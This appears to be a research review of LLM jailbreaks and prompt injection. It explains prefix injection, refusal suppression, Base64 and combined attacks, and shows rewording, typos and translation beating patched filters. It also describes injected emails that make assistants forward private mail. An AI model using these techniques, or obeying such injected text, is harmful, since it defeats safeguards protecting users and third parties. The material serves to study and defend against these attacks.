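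The earliest copy of DAN in the collection was posted on 8 January 2023 to a Reddit forum for useful prompts. Variants began to appear on other forums and on Discord about a month later. On average, a group of similar prompts reached the websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One group took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to risk attracting attention by posting the prompts publicly. Researchers who collect public prompts will therefore miss some attacks and find others late.

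The prompts also became longer. The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt, but length had no statistically significant relationship with success. Many jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so they are difficult to filter without also blocking ordinary role play.

### Patching and its limits

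Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates, which is much better evidence of patching than users' impressions of DAN 5.0.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The November version answered plain questions as readily as the earlier ones, so OpenAI had not made it more cautious about the subjects themselves. But it refused even a harmless question, such as a simple sum, when the team combined it with a blocked jailbreak. OpenAI had most likely added a safeguard that recognized the jailbreak text, though it had not announced one.

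Such a safeguard is vulnerable to rewording. When the team added random typing errors to 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Errors in 10% of the words raised the best rate to 85.7%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back, or having a language model paraphrase them, also restored much of their effect. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. Three prompts from outside the large groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version without any changes.

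Filters outside the model had a similar weakness. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks a reply for prohibited content, lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt against the March version from 99.4% to 56.3%. Across all 55 prompts, it lowered the average by only 9 percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by 3 or less.

A lower success rate on known prompts therefore shows that the developer has dealt with those prompts, and perhaps with similar ones, but not that the patched model is safe. To find out whether the underlying weakness remains, a tester has to attack the patched model with new prompts, as the rewording experiment did. Even if those fail, the tester may not have thought of the right prompt. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's study made nearly 39,000 attempts without trying the role play that the company's own staff knew to be effective.

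The collections also cannot show how common working jailbreaks are. People mainly share prompts they believe to be effective, and both studies left out the many attempts that users must have discarded. Working jailbreaks could therefore be very rare among all the prompts someone might write, despite the 87% success rate among prompts from Jailbreak Chat. There is some evidence that popularity is not a good guide to effectiveness. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups on the March version of GPT-3.5, and these succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, almost as often as the popular ones. Sixteen had success rates above 95%.

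In 2025, Li and colleagues found that readable prompts can still get past some later models. But they used a trained investigator model to write the prompts, and such a program can make far more attempts than a person. For their 2026 survey, Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that when a model works as an agent, a filter can make its final reply safe while its plans, stored memory or use of tools remain unsafe. Both models are small and have public weights, so these results do not show how often hand-written prompts succeed against the leading commercial chatbots of 2026.

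## Why safety training failed against hand-written jailbreaks, July 2023

Liu and colleagues had sorted the prompts from Jailbreak Chat by their wording, which does not explain why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes, both in the way developers train chatbots. They built new attacks based on each cause and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

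### Two proposed causes

A developer trains a chatbot to predict ordinary text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals don't conflict on most messages. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where a prompt sets the first two goals against the third. For example, a developer might train an assistant never to reveal how a film ends, and a user might then ask it for a review whose last paragraph begins "In the final scene". Following the instruction and continuing the sentence naturally would both lead the assistant to reveal the ending, and only its training about endings would discourage that.

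The other cause, mismatched generalization, is that a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. It first learns from an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses far less data. If all the refusals about film endings were in plain English, a model that can read Morse code might answer the same question in Morse code because it hasn't learned that the rule applies there too.

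Prefix injection exploits competing objectives. The user asks the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase and then deal with the request. Wei and colleagues suggest that this works in two steps. The phrase looks harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer. The probability of success is roughly

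$$P(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{opening})$$

If a model writes the opening 60% of the time and goes on to answer in 90% of those cases, the attack works 54% of the time, even if the model almost always refuses the request on its own. The suffix attack published later that month searched for suffixes that would make the model begin with a similar opening.

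Refusal suppression instructs the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. A model trained to follow instructions then assigns less probability to the tokens that begin a refusal. Once it has begun an answer, it is unlikely to abruptly switch to refusing. According to Wei and colleagues, the DAN prompts combined detailed instructions about a character with a fixed label at the start of each reply, and this label acts as an injected prefix.

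The paper's main example of mismatched generalization is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models probably learned to read it from web text, and safety training probably contained few or no requests written in it. Other attacks of this kind used ciphers, left out vowels, buried the request among unrelated tasks, or asked for an unusual output format.

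### The experiment

Wei and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send messages through a chat interface but could not change the developer's instructions or the earlier conversation. They made one exception, for an attack on the GPT models that replaced the developer's instructions. They collected the replies in April and May 2023.

Sixteen of the 32 requests in the first set were all the harmful examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report. The team adapted the other 16 from attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. These were difficult targets because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. GPT-4 wrote the 317 requests in the second set. The team removed any that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, and did not look at this set until they had collected the replies.

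The researchers tried 30 methods, including controls such as sending the request unchanged. Four were popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, two used a language model to disguise the request, and three combined several simple techniques. The researchers read the replies themselves and classified each as a refusal, a harmful reply on the topic of the request, or unclear, for example when the model had misread a cipher. Only harmful, on-topic replies counted as successes. The table gives the success rates for some of the methods on the 32 requests, so each request counts for about three percentage points.

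| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 for request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request buried among unrelated tasks | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| AIM, a public role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Three techniques combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| Four techniques combined | 69% | 84% | 3% |
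| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three combinations included prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64. On GPT-4 and Claude, they worked much better than any of their component techniques alone. Results were similar on the larger set, where the combination of five techniques succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4 and 87% of requests to Claude.

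The last row represents an adaptive attacker, who can try every attack on a request and needs only one to succeed. This attacker's success rate rises with the number of attacks. If 28 attacks each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. But the adaptive attacker did nearly as well on the larger set with only three attacks, succeeding 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

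Claude's results also show the limits of training against one kind of attack. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. They write that every role-play attack on it failed, although their table lists a 9% success rate for one that also used a form of prefix injection. Under two of the role-play prompts, Claude refused even a harmless question about a mythical creature. The training had apparently taught it to reject the form of those prompts, whatever the user asked, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

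### How well the ablations support the explanation

An attack can succeed for reasons other than the proposed one, so Wei and colleagues ran ablations, versions of an attack with one part changed or removed.

A variant of prefix injection replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting. Successes fell from 7 of the 32 requests to 2 on GPT-4, and from 9 to 1 on GPT-3.5. This supports the claim that the content of the opening matters, though the gap on GPT-4 is small enough that the choice of requests could explain it. Both versions failed every time on Claude, so the comparison can't show whether the opening matters for that model.

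To test refusal suppression, the researchers reversed its rules, so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers. Successes fell to zero on all three models, from 8 on GPT-4, 5 on Claude and 9 on GPT-3.5. However, the reversed rules push the model towards refusing, so they are not a neutral comparison. A better comparison is another attack from the same study, which had the same layout but only had rules about punctuation, long words and the word "the". It succeeded on 7 requests to GPT-4, 8 to Claude and 22 to GPT-3.5. Rules unrelated to refusal worked about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4 and Claude, and much better on GPT-3.5.

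According to Wei and colleagues, a rule against long words makes refusals less likely because refusals tend to use a formal, professional style. That is plausible, but it makes competing objectives a very flexible idea, since almost any instruction that happens to work could count as competing with safety.

The Base64 ablations suggest that unfamiliar input does not fully explain why the attack worked. Encoding only the request succeeded on 9% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude, compared with 34% and 38% when the reply was encoded too. In one published example, GPT-4 decoded the request, wrote it out in English and then refused it. An encoded reply may prevent this by keeping the whole exchange in a form that safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues also point out that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses, and prefix injection relies on the same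 effect. The two causes therefore overlap even in their clearest examples.

The combined attacks can't separate the two explanations, because each attack draws on both. More fundamentally, Wei and colleagues had no access to the three models' weights or training data, so they could not check whether safety training had left out Base64. They describe their evidence as indirect and call for studies on open models.

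### What the explanation predicts about larger models

If mismatched generalization is right, greater ability can create new weaknesses. Base64 attacks rarely succeeded on GPT-3.5 because it could not understand the requests. 91% of its replies were unclear, and it also failed to answer the harmless question in the same encoding. GPT-4 could understand Base64, so the attack began to work. Wei and colleagues expected this pattern to continue. GPT-4 often misread ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and they suggested that a successor might read it reliably.

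Other attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. The success rate of the AIM prompt fell from 97% to 75%, and that of another role-play prompt fell from 66% to zero. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4 had also received more effective safety training. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues argue that scale makes no difference because the conflict is in the training objective. They take GPT-4's training to follow that of InstructGPT, whose RLHF stage maximized, in simplified form,

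$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalizes the new model $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The third rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text $z$ well. Improving safety through the first term can therefore worsen the other two, but this trade-off doesn't prove that training must leave jailbreaks possible. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a model can reach for a given KL divergence from its starting point, and finds that choosing the best of several replies comes close to that limit. That result applies to reward and doesn't describe how a model behaves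 under attack.

Wei and colleagues conclude from both arguments that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 will miss a harmful request written in it. They also suggest bringing human values into training from the start instead of adding them at the end.

### Later research on the two causes

Many researchers have adopted the two categories, but few have tested them directly. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) uses both to explain why models tend to give harmful answers when a request extends over several messages. Competing objectives apply because the model tries to follow the user's instructions from one message to the next, and mismatched generalization applies because developers had included few such conversations in safety training. Both explanations may be true, but observing a failure that fits both categories cannot show which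 one matters more.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and describes the reasons for the failures as "insufficiently understood". It tries to refine the theory by examining which areas of language each stage of training covers.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims empirical support for mismatched generalization. It argues that a model may resist several techniques one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training didn't cover the combination. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern. But a combination could also work because it adds more instructions that compete with refusal, so its success alone doesn't identify the cause. A more direct test would train two copies of an open model on the same refusals, one with encoded examples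 and one without, and then compare their responses to a cipher that neither saw in safety training.

A different approach sets the two categories aside and measures how much protection safety training provides. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat an attack as alignment in reverse, with the attacker maximizing an unsafe reward $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ where the developer had maximized a safe one, $R_{\text{safe}}$. Their measure, the "Safety-Net", compares a model optimized fully for the unsafe reward with one that starts from the safe model and then trains for the unsafe reward. The larger the gap in unsafe reward between them, the more protection remains. They prove that the gap is at most

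$$\max_y (R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}) - \min_y (R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}})$$

This sets an upper limit on the protection but doesn't guarantee any, since the actual gap may be far smaller. The definition also involves retraining the model, whereas a jailbreak doesn't change its weights. Beetham and colleagues report that the measure correlates with attack success in a first experiment. That would make it useful for comparing models, though it doesn't explain why a particular prompt works.

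### A theoretical bound on prompt length

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if an aligned model has any probability of showing a bad behaviour, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. They first posted the paper in April 2023, three months before *Jailbroken*.

Their theory assigns every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness, and describes a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. It treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

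$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Alignment makes the weight $\alpha$ very small, but a prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two parts. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that the ill-behaved part would be much more likely to write therefore raises that part's influence on the next sentence. The theorem requires three things:

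- The weight $\alpha$ is above zero.
- The ill-behaved part has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence must on average raise the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by more than some fixed $\beta > 0$.

Under these conditions there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$ one chooses, with a length in sentences of

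$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million, that each sentence makes the ill-behaved part ten times as likely relative to the other part ($\beta \approx 2.3$), and that $\epsilon = 0.1$. The formula gives 7.6, so eight sentences are enough. If better training reduces $\alpha$ by another factor of a million, the attacker needs only six more sentences.

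Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards, under somewhat stronger assumptions for the first two. A standing instruction to behave well increases the required prompt length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies counteract the attack. Choosing the best of $n$ replies adds only $\log n / \beta$ sentences, which would be about 1.2 for 16 replies with the numbers above.

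The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The first condition excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. The second is much stronger, since it requires a part of the model that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, even a request for a cake recipe. Wolf and colleagues correctly reason that one can always divide a model into better-behaved and worse-behaved parts, for instance by the source of the training text, but the worse part may not meet the second and third conditions. The paper's summary, which refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, is therefore broader than the theorem.

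The proof also requires an attacker to draw the prompt from the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model. As a substitute, in a later version of the paper, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show the negative side of agreeableness, a personality trait, and fed its sentences to the original model. The original's behaviour turned negative after roughly three sentences, about as the theory predicted from the measured distance between the two models. A standard instruction to behave well, placed at the start, delayed this by about one sentence.

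This shows that the mechanism can work on a real aligned model. But making the substitute required the model's weights, which ChatGPT's users did not have. The experiment also measured disagreeable statements, not detailed help with a harmful task, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, but shorter prompts may also work, so limiting prompt length may not prevent the attack. The theory assumes that the model's response depends only on its fixed weights and the text it receives, so it doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the reply.

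Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large for the RLHF model as for the same model before alignment. RLHF may thus make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. Since the required length is divided by $\beta$, a fivefold increase could cancel the benefit of reducing $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in $10^{15}$. They leave this as a conjecture, based on two behaviours in one family of models.

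The theorem fits role-play jailbreaks better than ciphers. A prompt full of a misbehaving character's words resembles text from an ill-behaved source, but a short question in Base64 doesn't obviously resemble such text. Mismatched generalization is a more natural explanation for ciphers.

### Do jailbroken models keep their abilities?

A model that answers a harmful request may still answer it badly. Wei and colleagues did not score the accuracy of replies, though many seemed informative to them. This omission matters most for disguised requests, because the model has to decode the question, and sometimes encode its answer, while working out what to say. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the jailbreak tax.

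In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's Claude models lost when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. An attacker would look for the wording that gets the best answers, so the team tried ten wordings for each jailbreak and kept the best result. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

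Much of the difference came from how well the models decoded ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and answers were more accurate where decoding succeeded. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy by less than 10% on average for every model except Haiku 4.5. The decoding results support part of Wei and colleagues' prediction, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that more capable models would understand more kinds of disguised input. They don't show that such models are easier to jailbreak, because the questions were harmless and gave the models little reason to refuse. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against the classifiers that Anthropic now uses to screen requests and replies.

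The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on a test that mainly requires recalling biology facts and by 21.8% on one that requires difficult scientific reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding uses capacity the model would otherwise use for reasoning, but they did not test this. They also cite *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which found that models reason poorly when they write their reasoning in cipher, even if they can translate the cipher accurately.

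Earlier measurements varied widely. According to Zhu and colleagues, *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss from some attacks and a loss of more than 90% from others that use a language model to rephrase the request. Those tests used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both less capable than Opus 4.6.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer should not count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model less useful to an attacker. Their evidence comes from one company's models, and they assume that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. Their conclusion may also not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary test of the model as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

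## Carlini and colleagues' test of text attacks, June 2023

By June 2023, users had jailbroken ChatGPT by hand many times. It was less clear whether a program could find jailbreaks for an aligned chatbot, because ARCA and earlier search methods had mostly targeted models without refusal training. On 26 June, Carlini and colleagues posted *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They ran ARCA and GBDA on the chatbot Vicuna, and neither attack produced toxic replies in more than 8% of attempts. Vicuna's training might have made it robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find working inputs. To find out, the team tested the attacks on problems where they knew a working input existed, and the attacks failed on most of these problems.

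### Malicious users and malicious third parties

Carlini and colleagues use the term "adversarial alignment" for the question of whether an aligned model stays aligned on inputs an adversary has built. One of the two kinds of adversary they distinguish is a malicious user, who writes the chatbot's input and wants the harmful output, as the people who shared DAN prompts did.

A malicious third party attacks a model that someone else is using. For example, an attacker might send instructions to a user whose assistant reads and writes emails, and the assistant might follow them and forward private messages to the attacker. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied as data overrides the application's instructions. The attacker may face stricter limits than a malicious user, for example if the victim must not notice the text.

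Security researchers first used "prompt injection" for attacks in which users typed instructions that overrode an application's own or made it reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which a third party plants the instructions, which they named indirect prompt injection. They argue that these attacks work because applications that retrieve outside text blur the line between data and instructions. An attacker can put the instructions on a web page that a search chatbot will read, in an email, or in shared code that a code-completion tool will load. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page the user was viewing, and the team could steer it with hidden text on that page. An attacker can also trick users into pasting in the instructions. If an email assistant copies the instructions into the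 messages it sends, the attack can spread like a computer worm.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated prompt injection attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built with GPT-4. They wrote the injected instructions in ordinary language, without access to any model's weights, and noted that these attacks take much less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning.

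Carlini and colleagues mainly wanted to measure a model's worst-case behaviour, though they expected their attacks to be usable in both settings. An engineer might similarly test a self-driving car under hostile conditions without expecting anyone to cause a crash. Their attacks needed the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights of an open aligned model can usually download the unaligned model it came from. A real attacker would therefore gain little from breaking Vicuna, but doing so would show that alignment training can fail. This matters more if, as some researchers believe, a single failure of a far more capable system could be catastrophic.

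The team therefore accepted any input that worked, including gibberish. They kept the constraints of a chat application, in which the attacker chooses only $X$, while the text before it, $P_{\text{pre}}$, and after it, $P_{\text{post}}$, is fixed. This means the attacker lacks the control over the final tokens that Jones and colleagues had given ARCA.

### Toxic words and the harmful prefix

As their measure of harm, Carlini and colleagues chose toxic language, mainly because a program can check for it. Their function $\text{isToxic}$ returns true if the reply contains a word or phrase from a chosen list, and an attack succeeds if

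$$\text{isToxic}\big(\text{Gen}(P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}})\big) = \text{true}$$

where $\text{Gen}$ stands for the model's reply. They call this definition extremely simplistic. It misses a politely worded set of dangerous instructions, and it counts a reply that uses a listed word only to object to it.

A chatbot that samples its replies can answer the same message differently each time. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an attack on such a model as successful if the probability of a toxic reply exceeds some threshold $\varepsilon$. In their experiments they set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most likely next token. This makes the results repeatable but leaves out attackers who ask again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied repeated attempts against image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and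 Hinders Evaluators*. If a classifier with random behaviour gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each independent try, it gives the right answer $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 tries, that is about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot user who keeps regenerating a reply.

Searching directly for a toxic reply is expensive. The program would have to generate the reply one token at a time, check it, and then send gradients back through every one of those steps. A reply of 200 tokens would take 200 runs of the model for each candidate input. Carlini and colleagues instead chose a short harmful text $t$ of $j$ tokens and searched for an input that made the reply begin with it. The loss is then

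$$-\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log P\big(t_i \mid P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},\; t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

The program has all of $t$ in advance, so it can put the whole text into the model's input and compute every term in a single run.

This harmful-prefix objective is based on the assumption that a model that begins its response with harmful text will continue in the same way. Carlini and colleagues report that this happened, and the prefix injection that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 also relies on a model's tendency to continue as it began. Prefix injection asks for an agreeable opening phrase that is harmless by itself, whereas here the opening itself must be harmful. Success is therefore easier to check but may be harder to achieve, since alignment training discourages those words.

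### Results on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna

The team took ordinary conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset of exchanges between people and an assistant, and cut each one off after a random number of rounds. The attacker then tried to make the model output a toxic text of one to three tokens, taken from Jones and colleagues' collection. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question.

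The three models differed in their training. GPT-2 was neither a chatbot nor aligned. Carlini and colleagues describe their LLaMA, which came from Meta, as trained to chat but without any explicit attempt at alignment. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA whose developers had fine-tuned it to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful text. (The paper's link for Vicuna leads to an announcement of StableVicuna, a related model trained with RLHF, so it isn't certain which of the two the team attacked.)

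| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% ± 4 | 84% ± 3 | 12% ± 3 | 16% ± 3 |
| LLaMA | 2% ± 1 | 61% ± 6 | 1% ± 1 | 10% ± 1 |
| Vicuna | 6% ± 2 | 8% ± 2 | 0% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 |

The team didn't run HotFlip or the search of Wallace and colleagues, on the grounds that ARCA generalizes and outperforms them.

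Carlini and colleagues call both attacks largely ineffective, which is a fair description of GBDA and of the Vicuna results, but not of ARCA on GPT-2, or on LLaMA when the tokens came after the question. They say the result isn't surprising because, in an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, ARCA had made GPT-2 write toxic text less than 40% of the time even when it controlled every token before the output, and the fixed marker should make the task harder. But ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 in the new test was far above 40%. The new test was easier in at least two ways. ARCA had 30 tokens, compared with at most eight in the earlier experiment, and a toxic phrase anywhere in the reply counted, whereas Jones and colleagues had required an exact match to the target output.

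Placement mattered most for LLaMA. ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when the optimized tokens came after the question, separated from the reply only by the marker for the assistant's turn, but 2% of the time when they came before the question. A third party's tokens would often come before the question, for example if a user pastes in a document and then asks about it.

Moving the tokens closer made almost no difference on Vicuna, so distance can't be the main reason ARCA failed. With the tokens after the question, the gap between 61% for LLaMA and 8% for Vicuna is the table's best evidence that alignment training protected the model, at least against these attacks. But this compares only two models, which may have differed in other ways.

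When the tokens came before the question, however, ARCA succeeded slightly less often on LLaMA (2%) than on Vicuna (6%), although LLaMA had no alignment training. LLaMA's low rate must have some other cause, such as a search that couldn't influence the reply from that far away. Since a low success rate is possible without alignment training, Vicuna's 6% is hard to interpret.

The team also read a sample of the replies. Most of those the word search had flagged were toxic, but in fewer than ten cases the label was doubtful. In one, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help politely. In another, it followed an abusive opening with a note that such language was inappropriate. These replies began with the target text and then returned to normal, so a harmful prefix doesn't always lead to a harmful reply. The true success rates on Vicuna may therefore be slightly lower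 than reported.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

Carlini (2023), in the talk slides *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, gave two possible explanations for the low numbers, either "the attack is bad" or "the alignment worked". Researchers studying image classifiers had faced the same problem for years. Developers would propose a defence, attack it unsuccessfully and declare it robust, and someone else would later break it with a better attack.

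Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a check for this. Instead of looking for a better attack, they altered the defended classifier so that it was certain to have a weakness, and then checked whether the developer's attack could find it. For a given image and a limit on how far an attacker may change it, the check works as follows:

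1. Sample some images well inside the limit and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the first group one label and the second group another.
3. Confirm that it separates the two groups perfectly. Every image in the second group is now a known adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the developer's attack on the altered classifier. If it finds no adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.
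5. Try a similar number of random changes as well, to measure how hard the problem is.

For 11 of 13 published defences, the attacks the developers had used in testing failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the remaining two. They compare a failed check to an error in a mathematical proof, because the theorem may still be true but the proof no longer gives any reason to believe it.

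Lucas and colleagues supplied a second idea, using brute force to establish that a weakness exists. They systematically searched part of the region around an image for inputs that the classifier got wrong, and used what they found to verify an attack's results. This requires a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, as a language model does at temperature zero.

### The brute-force tests

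Carlini and colleagues could not easily use brute force to find prompts that produced toxic text, because if they had picked a toxic word first, they might have searched for a very long time without finding a prompt for it. They instead started from the model's own rare outputs and used those as targets.

Carlini and colleagues took many short pieces of text from Wikipedia. They placed sequences $s$ of a fixed number of tokens in front of each piece $p$ and recorded GPT-2's output for each combination $s \,\|\, p$. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million at random.

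GPT-2 can continue some pieces of text, such as "How are you doing?", in thousands of ways depending on what came before, but it nearly always continues others the same way. In the team's example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" in almost any context, but if the preceding text is "The first name [", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The team looked for pieces like "Barack", with one dominant continuation and a few rare exceptions, and made the rarest output the target. An attack succeeded if it found any sequence that produced that output when placed before the same piece of text, even if it was not the sequence brute force had found.

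The piece of text sits between the attacker's tokens and the output, as the template marker does in a chatbot. Each test therefore measures whether the attacker can control output that doesn't directly follow those tokens, with less computation and fewer complications than testing a chat model.

The researchers fixed the prevalence of the target, the share of random sequences that produce it, at one in a million. A million random tries will on average contain one that works. The chance of at least one success is

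$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

A search for a single target chosen in advance would fail more than a third of the time. Working backwards avoids this problem because the team could use any suitable output that turned up. If a piece of text has ten outputs of this rarity, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. The team could also discard a piece of text that yielded nothing suitable and try the next.

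Even at a prevalence of one in a million, there are many solutions. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token sequences, of which about 2,500 would work. The prevalence figure may be rough, because an output that appeared only once in a million samples could plausibly have a true prevalence anywhere between one in 40 million and six in a million. Some tests may therefore have been much harder than others.

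The eight sets of tests differed in the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20) and in the length of the target. The table gives the average share of tests passed. In the lower rows the attacker had extra tokens. With five times as many, for example, the attacker controlled 50 tokens in a ten-token test.

| Tokens the attacker could use | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
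| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

Brute force scores 100% because the team kept only problems that it had solved this way. The last column therefore shows that solutions exist, but it isn't a fair comparison of methods. ARCA probably did much better than random guessing would have with the same number of tries. With Jones and colleagues' settings, it would measure the true objective for at most 16,000 candidates on a ten-token test, and 16,000 random guesses would find a one-in-a-million output less than 2% of the time. The gradient evidently helped, but ARCA still failed to find most of the solutions.

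Carlini and colleagues stress that they don't consider ARCA or GBDA faulty. Both methods largely succeed at their intended tasks, but controlling an output from a distance is harder.

### What the tests imply about Vicuna

The argument has four premises:

1. ARCA and GBDA rarely made Vicuna produce toxic text.
2. This would happen if Vicuna were robust, but also if the attacks were too weak to find inputs that do exist.
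3. On GPT-2, both attacks missed most of the solutions that brute force had shown to exist.
4. GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model, so the attacks would probably miss existing solutions on Vicuna too.

The failure of these attacks is therefore poor evidence that Vicuna is robust, but the tests on GPT-2 don't show that Vicuna can be broken. If no input could make Vicuna produce harmful output, even a perfect attack would fail, and the GPT-2 tests would have had the same results.

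Brute force never made an aligned model do anything harmful in this experiment. The inputs it found were for GPT-2, which was not aligned, and the outputs were rare words such as a closing bracket, not toxic ones. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because its claim that brute force can find adversarial inputs even when current attacks fail appears in a discussion of aligned text models.

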